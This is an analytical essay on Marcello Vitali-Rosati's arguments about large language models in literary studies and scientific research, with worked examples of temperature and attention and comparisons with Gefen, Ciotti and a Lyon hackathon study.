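Gefen thinks that AI reopens the question of what literature is. He begins with an experiment in which he asked GPT-3 twice, "what is literature?". One answer was a repetitive dialogue about literature as a means of exchange. The other was a strange scene in which a man rocks on his chair, fears that others will confuse him with people who die, and bursts into falsetto laughter. Gefen cut both texts but changed nothing else. He explains that they differ because the strange scene was generated at a higher "temperature", a setting that controls how far the program strays from the most likely words.

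He then asks who wrote them. The candidates include the makers of the algorithm, the writers whose work it was trained on, a sort of collective intelligence, and Gefen himself, who typed the question. He also asks how a critic should explain the irony in the second text, since irony seems to require someone who means something other than what they say. And he wonders what becomes of originality, central to modern literature since the eighteenth century, if it is an adjustable setting.

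Gefen, like Vitali-Rosati, does not believe in a clean break with the past. Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* described a machine that produces books in 1726, Théo Lutz was making "stochastic texts" in 1959, and Italo Calvino speculated in 1967 about literature as a process of combination. The poet Stéphane Mallarmé had dreamed of a pure work from which the poet's voice would disappear. The two men draw different conclusions from this history. Vitali-Rosati uses it to reassure people that literature will carry on, since the tools are old. Gefen thinks the machines make old questions about authors and originality practical, because an editor or a court may now need an answer. Gefen's position fits the evidence better, since a practice with a long history can still cause new difficulties when anyone can do it in seconds.

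### Creativity in 2025 and 2026

Vitali-Rosati himself discussed temperature in a lecture on 2 June 2025. The abstract, in the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *Marcello Vitali-Rosati est confériencier invité @ DHSI* (2025), proposes looking for one or more formal definitions of creativity, starting from temperature, and sets aside the question of whether machines can be creative.

A model gives each possible next token i a score, z_i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature. Suppose the text so far is "The sea was" and the only candidates are "calm", "black" and "literate", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, "calm" rises to 87% and "literate" falls below 2%. At 2,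 "calm" drops to 51% and "literate" rises to 19%.

This is a model of definition in his sense, but it is incomplete as a definition of creativity. At a high enough temperature, the program picks tokens almost at random, and few readers would call the resulting nonsense creative. Psychologists usually require a creative product to be good or useful as well as original, and temperature affects only how unlikely the words are. It does show that some of the smoothness he complains of results from an adjustable setting.

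In April 2026 he spoke at a conference on artificial creativity in Nice and Cannes, and was one of its six organisers. Université Côte d'Azur's announcement, *Conference on Artificial Creativity* (2026), does not summarise his talk, but its general text warns that LLMs risk "homogenizing thought" by imposing the worldviews of large technology companies. It calls on literature and the other humanities to defend a plurality of intelligences and cultures. If he shares this view, he now sees a greater danger than he did in 2024, though his earlier prediction was about literature rather than thought in general.

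A month earlier, he had spoken publicly with Anne Alombert about *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On Artificial Stupidity") at a Montréal bookshop. Alombert had visited his laboratory that morning. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *A discussion with Anne Alombert* (2026) lists the morning's topics, including the political effects of generative AI and ways to ensure diversity in recommendations on platforms such as YouTube, but does not report who argued what.

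Alombert's position is clearer in *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (La Grande Conversation, 2026). She agrees with Vitali-Rosati that writing tools affect thought, and also claims that they change how neurons connect. She says that people who learn to write by hand and read on paper form different connections from those who type and read on a screen full of notifications, and that areas of the brain that fall out of use are hard to bring back. She cites the MIT experiment, in which Kosmyna and colleagues recorded weaker connectivity between brain regions in people while they were writing with ChatGPT. But the experiment is too limited to show a lasting loss, because the researchers measured brain activity during only a handful of sessions, and only 18 people came back for the last one, in which those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it.

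## The 2024 blog post on using and studying chatbots in research

In "Scientific rationality, human fuzziness, and trendy corporate logic", Vitali-Rosati argues that nothing a researcher does with an LLM counts as science, although research on LLMs themselves can. He posted the text on 27 November 2024, the day he presented it at a Montréal workshop on AI and the digital humanities. This field applies computing to subjects such as literature and history, and also examines computing critically.

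Vitali-Rosati uses "scientific rationality" to mean knowledge that people can state exactly, such as how to add 2 and 2. Human fuzziness covers what people do without knowing how they do it, and his main example is speaking. He relies on the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who called science the knowledge we understand well enough to teach to a computer, and called dealing with the rest an art. Corporate logic means valuing whatever gives fast, saleable results. Vitali-Rosati asks why a chatbot that "babbles" excites people when a program that calculates the exact time of the next eclipse does not.

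Knuth's test no longer works as well as it did. Engineers got computers to chat without first understanding how language works, by writing a training procedure and letting the program adjust itself. A computer's ability to do a task is therefore no longer proof that anybody understands the task, which gives Vitali-Rosati a good reason to want the programs studied.

### Three objections to using chatbots

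Vitali-Rosati had heard people say that they used ChatGPT to transcribe manuscripts or add TEI markup, and that it "works well". TEI, the Text Encoding Initiative, is a standard set of labels for scholarly texts. An editor can use it to record that "Paris" is a Trojan prince in one line and a city in another. Vitali-Rosati argues that a result is scientific only if the method is well described, reproducible, explainable and suited to its purpose. He doesn't dispute that ChatGPT's results may be good, but notes that someone could also get a difficult calculation right by luck.

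His first objection is that an LLM's output varies, whereas a sound experiment gives the same result when repeated. Most of this variation disappears if the software is set to always pick the most probable token, or to start its random draws from the same recorded number. Small differences may remain because processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order. A researcher can control these settings with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and can keep the same version for years. Users of a commercial chatbot have less control, and the company can replace the model without asking them.

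He also writes that "science is deterministic", which is wrong. Physicists estimate quantities from random draws, and doctors assign patients to treatments at random. When they repeat the work, they get slightly different numbers, so they report how large the differences are. A historian could likewise run a transcription ten times and report how often the runs disagree. Fixed settings also don't guarantee quality, because a model that uses them will repeat its mistakes.

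His second objection is that researchers should know how their tools work, and chatbots are opaque. This is his strongest point against commercial products. An open-weight model removes the secrecy, but even someone with all its billions of weights may be unable to explain why it read a "u" as an "n". The same is true of handwriting-recognition programs, which are usually neural networks too. A month before the post, the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities released a podcast episode about these programs, which it said greatly speed up transcription through machine learning.

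Historians can use such programs because they can measure the programs' errors. They transcribe some pages by hand, compare them with the program's version, and divide the number of wrong, missing and added characters by the number of characters in the correct text. If a page of 2,000 characters has 30 wrong, 6 missing and 4 added, the error rate is 2%. But the error rate doesn't show what kinds of errors the program makes. An LLM may replace an odd medieval spelling with a familiar one, which would hardly matter to someone studying trade routes but would ruin a study of spelling. Vitali-Rosati is right that "it works well" means little unless we know what the transcription is for.

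Thirdly, he objects that researchers use one application for everything, when they should build a method for each piece of work. Some evidence on this comes from an experiment described by Ciotti (2026), in *Una Agenda sull’AI generativa per le Digital Humanities*. Tobias Blanke's Deep Culture team repeated three older studies, replacing the original programs with general open-weight models:

| Task | Result with the general models |
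|---|---|
| Sorting documents into two classes | 100% accuracy after four examples, equal to the purpose-built programs |
| Extracting keywords | 5 to 9 percentage points behind the purpose-built program |
| Dating texts | Wrong by about 20 years on average, against 0.74 years in the original study |

In the dating task, at least one model defaulted to the middle year of the collection. Ciotti adds that the largest commercial models might do much better, but many humanities researchers could not afford them. Only by testing the general tool could the team learn that it was excellent at one task and useless at another.

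The accurate program in the dating study was built on a language model, BERT, a relative of GPT that Google released in 2018. The Ancient Greek model that Vitali-Rosati's team tested on the Greek Anthology seven weeks after the post was also a BERT, according to the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities. Anyone can download that model, its makers trained it for one language, and it can give the same numbers each time for the same poem. His objections hardly apply to it, and they would have been easier to defend if he had written "commercial chatbot" instead of "LLM".

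### A proof from an opaque model

Mathematics is a harder case for Ciotti, who calls recent models' results in mathematical research astonishing. One of his examples is OpenAI's announcement on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of separate objects such as points and lines.

OpenAI does not let outsiders inspect its leading models, and nobody would expect one of them to write the same proof twice. Such a proof is still knowledge, because a mathematician can check each step without knowing where it came from. Scientists also accept ideas with obscure origins. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene had come to him in a daydream, and other chemists accepted it on the evidence. Vitali-Rosati's example of the lucky calculation differs from a proof because it gives only a number, without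 the reasons for it.

He could reply that science is about understanding, which comes only when mathematicians work through such a proof and can explain why it holds. That seems a fair description of their part. But this reply would also mean that using an LLM can be part of scientific work, which he denies in the post.

The example doesn't apply to all work in the humanities. An editor can check a transcription against a photograph of the manuscript, but an interpretation of a poem can't be checked that way or proved step by step. If a chatbot suggests an interpretation, the scholar still has to find the evidence in the poem and make the argument, which is most of the work.

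### What attention may reveal about language

Vitali-Rosati would rather have scholars study how the models work. People speak without being able to explain how, so a program that uses language well might contain an exact account of something they know only as a skill. He follows Juan Luis Gastaldi, a philosopher of science at ETH Zurich, in saying that LLMs rest on the structuralist view of language that goes back to Saussure. Vitali-Rosati thinks their fluency "partially" confirms that view, because knowing the relations among words seems to be enough for speaking.

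He most wants an explanation of attention, the calculation that adjusts a model's representation of each token in the light of other tokens. The formula is:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The model computes three vectors, or lists of numbers, for each token. The query (Q) represents what would be relevant to that token, the key (K) is what other tokens' queries are compared with, and the value (V) is the content to pass on. Each query and key has d entries.

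In the calculation for "bank" in the phrase "river bank", with d = 4, the query for "bank" might be (1, 1, 1, 1), the key for "river" (1, 1, 1, 1) and the key for "bank" (1, 1, 0, 0).

1. Multiply the query by each key, entry by entry, and add up the results. "River" scores 4 and "bank" scores 2.
2. Divide by √4, which is 2. The scores become 2 and 1.
3. Apply softmax, the same function that gives the next-token probabilities. "River" gets e²/(e² + e¹), about 0.73, and "bank" gets about 0.27.
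4. Add 0.73 of the value for "river" to 0.27 of the value for "bank".

The model adds the result to its existing vector for "bank", which shifts the vector towards the waterside meaning and away from the financial one. Without the division in step 2, the weights would have been 0.88 and 0.12. Real queries and keys are much longer, so without the division, scores would often differ so much that one token would get nearly all the weight, which makes training harder. A large model repeats this calculation many times, in parallel and in successive layers.

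In this part of the post, Vitali-Rosati mistakenly writes that the space where tokens are positioned has as many dimensions as the model has "parameters". The number of dimensions is the length of each token's vector. The parameters are all the numbers that training adjusts, including those that produce the queries, keys and values. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but its token vectors have only 12,288 dimensions.

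A more serious difficulty is that the formula alone explains little about language. It is the same before training, when the model produces gibberish, so whatever the model has learned must be in its parameters. Ciotti thinks mathematical accounts are necessary but cannot explain how LLMs behave. He would add descriptions of their abilities and, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treat a model as if it had beliefs and goals wherever that helps predict what it does. He cites Anthropic researchers who found patterns inside the company's Claude models that correspond to recognisable concepts, and others that represent words the model has yet to produce. This is close to the research Vitali-Rosati asks for, but the company's own employees did it, on models whose internals outsiders cannot examine.

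The support for structuralism is also limited. Fluent output shows that relations among words are enough to produce good prose, but it leaves open whether meaning, for a person, consists only of those relations. ChatGPT is also a poor test because people rated its answers during later training, so it did not learn from a closed system of texts. A model trained on text alone would be a better test.

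Vitali-Rosati mentions the objection that a child learns to speak from far less language than an LLM needs, and sets it aside. Ciotti reports an answer from the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that models with no built-in grammar have learned complex syntax, so grammar need not be innate, however much data the models used. Their argument is a problem for Noam Chomsky's theory of an inborn grammar, but it gives little support to Saussure's theory of meaning.

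### Whether a language model can have a notion of truth

He argues from the structuralist view that, because developers train LLMs on relations within language, it is "impossible" for them to implement any notion of truth, if truth is the correspondence between an expression and a fact. An example from the same post suggests that their answers can still match the facts. He imagines a model filling the gap in a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, and giving Paris 50%, France 40% and Europe 7%. All three answers are true. Many people who wrote about the tower had seen it, so the relations among their words follow the facts fairly closely. The method fails where many writers repeat the same mistake.

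Developers also no longer train models only on relations among words. They give a model mathematical problems or programming tasks whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at each, the program marks them right or wrong however confidently they are written, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this method for its R1 model in January 2025, two months after the post.

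Such a model gives true answers more often, at least on the kinds of question it trained on. It is harder to say whether it has a notion of truth, because it might produce right answers without representing them as right. No program can grade an interpretation of an epigram, or the date of a letter when the evidence is lost. "Impossible" is too strong, but Vitali-Rosati could defend the weaker claim that learning from text does not guarantee truth.

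### Between adoption and refusal

Vitali-Rosati does not want scholars to avoid language models altogether. Two days after the talk, he held a working session with Gastaldi on explaining LLMs and combining them with deductive methods that start from explicit knowledge. In the abstract of a lecture he gave five days before the talk, he says that the political, economic and cultural arrangements behind the industry matter more than the contest between human and machine. He accepts programs that researchers can examine and adapt, but rejects the habit of asking a company's chatbot a question and keeping the answer.

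He has continued to speak about the subject. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *Searching and Understanding* (2026) announces a session with him on 9 March 2026 about whether language models are reshaping the humanities. According to the description, LLMs offer new ways to explore collections of texts but also change what counts as a valid interpretation. The organiser may have written the description, so it is weak evidence that he has changed his mind. In October 2026 he was due to speak on "Porphyry's Error: From the *Isagoge* to ChatGPT". The *Isagoge* is a third-century introduction to logic that deals with how to define things, so he is evidently still interested in the problem of definition.

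Fabio Ciotti, who teaches at the University of Rome Tor Vergata and spoke at the same workshop in 2024, is much more open to adopting generative AI. In his 2026 editorial he calls it an epistemological revolution and considers it futile to argue about the term when the change is so large. Vitali-Rosati opened his April 2024 article with such an argument. Ciotti thinks that, under expert supervision, researchers can now delegate every part of a project to some extent, from collecting texts to proposing interpretations.

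His main example is a 2024 experiment by Andrew Piper and Sunyam Bagga. They asked language models to label 15 features of stories, such as dialogue, conflict and breaks in chronological order, in short passages. Three literature students labelled 150 passages for comparison. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored about 0.79 against the students' majority label, and 0.95 when agreement with any one student was enough. It did very well on dialogue. It scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on conflict and abstraction, but the students also disagreed about those. A small open model trained on GPT-4's labels reached about 0.76. A team that doesn't want to depend on OpenAI could therefore use a model it controls and lose little accuracy, though that model would reproduce GPT-4's labelling tendencies.

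Ciotti admits that this kind of testing needs a reference answer, and that the most important questions in the humanities often have none. He proposes that Italian digital humanists write and keep revising a white paper on methods, uses and criteria for validation. It would cover reproducibility and dependence on proprietary systems, which are close to Vitali-Rosati's first two objections. Ciotti's plan is more useful than Vitali-Rosati's caution for a historian with ten thousand pages to transcribe, but that caution is still reasonable for interpretation, where the criteria do not exist yet.

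### Researchers at work in Lyon

Unlike either man's argument, *Ce que l'IA fait à l'écriture scientifique* (Ferret, Abry and colleagues, 2025) is based on watching researchers use the tools, at a hackathon (a short, intensive group project) in Lyon on 8 and 9 July 2025. The 32 people present, including six organisers, came from fields ranging from physics to translation studies. Five teams used LLMs to work with accounts of dreams, translations of a Zola novel, museum tours, students' reports and Covid-19 data.

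The organisers had installed open models on the university's own computers, partly to be independent of commercial platforms. Teams could set the temperature and other options, but needed someone who could program in Python. All the teams still turned to ChatGPT or a similar commercial chatbot through their personal accounts. These were easier to use, and in several cases people judged the answers better. The teams therefore had models available that addressed two of Vitali-Rosati's objections, but chose more convenient ones. He would recognise the corporate logic in that choice, though the teams also had only two days to finish a project.

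The Zola team's work complicates Vitali-Rosati's division between using and studying. The team wanted to know which of three English translations of *La Curée* was the most literal. The two translation specialists had to explain what "literal" meant before they could write instructions for the model, and the team arrived at indicators such as differences in length, density of vocabulary and closeness of syntax. Vitali-Rosati recommends defining terms in this way, and the team did so because it needed to use an LLM. Length was a crude indicator, since a very free translation can have the same number of words as the original, but the team had at least written down criteria that others could criticise.

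Teams also checked the output constantly. Members of the Covid-19 group were excited by an automatically produced graph until they noticed that its statistical method was not the best one. Ferret and colleagues conclude that the LLMs reorganised scientific work, which still took as much human effort as before. They did not time the work or compare it with that of teams working without LLMs, so this is an observer's judgement. The participants were also unusually alert, had little at stake, and helped to interpret the findings about themselves.

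### Journals, students and programming

Outside hackathons, many researchers use LLMs when they write for publication. Ferret and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical publications, which estimated that authors used LLMs for nearly 13% of the abstracts published in 2024. Journals therefore have to decide what to ask of authors. Vitali-Rosati is directly involved in this as director of Revue3.0, a partnership launched in November 2024 to rethink how humanities journals produce, distribute and validate knowledge. It includes 14 journals and the French-language platforms Érudit and OpenEdition.

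For the partnership's meeting on 16 and 17 November 2026, the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities announced a workshop on forms in which authors disclose their use of AI, and another on the tools and routines that editors seldom talk about. The first is about how to design the forms and how to bring them into conversations with authors. The announcement does not include Vitali-Rosati's own answer. Since a yes/no box for AI use would tell readers very little, a form based on his three objections might have authors state which model and version they used, with what settings, for what task, and how they checked the result.

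Vitali-Rosati takes no position on chatbots in student work in the blog post, and the announcements of his talks described here don't contain one either, though he may have stated one elsewhere. His theory would favour an assignment in which students investigate how a chatbot produced a paragraph over one in which they hand the paragraph in, but a teacher who accepted the theory could still either allow or ban chatbots for ordinary essays.

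From October 2023 to March 2024, his laboratory ran "Débugue tes humanités" ("Debug Your Humanities"), a free series of two-hour workshops for humanities scholars. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities lists eight sessions, which began with finding files on a computer and typing commands. Later sessions covered file formats, markup, managing references, tracking versions, archiving, text editors and the structure of data. In autumn 2024, Yann Audin, a doctoral student, taught three workshops on Python. In one of them, participants chose a concept, modelled it in code and looked at how Python's limits affected their reasoning.

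That exercise applies Vitali-Rosati's idea of a model of definition on a small scale, and chatbots have made it easy to skip. Ciotti points out that programs such as Claude Code can now carry out a whole experimental workflow. A student who asks one to model "irony" in Python will probably get a script that runs, but with a definition of irony supplied by the program.
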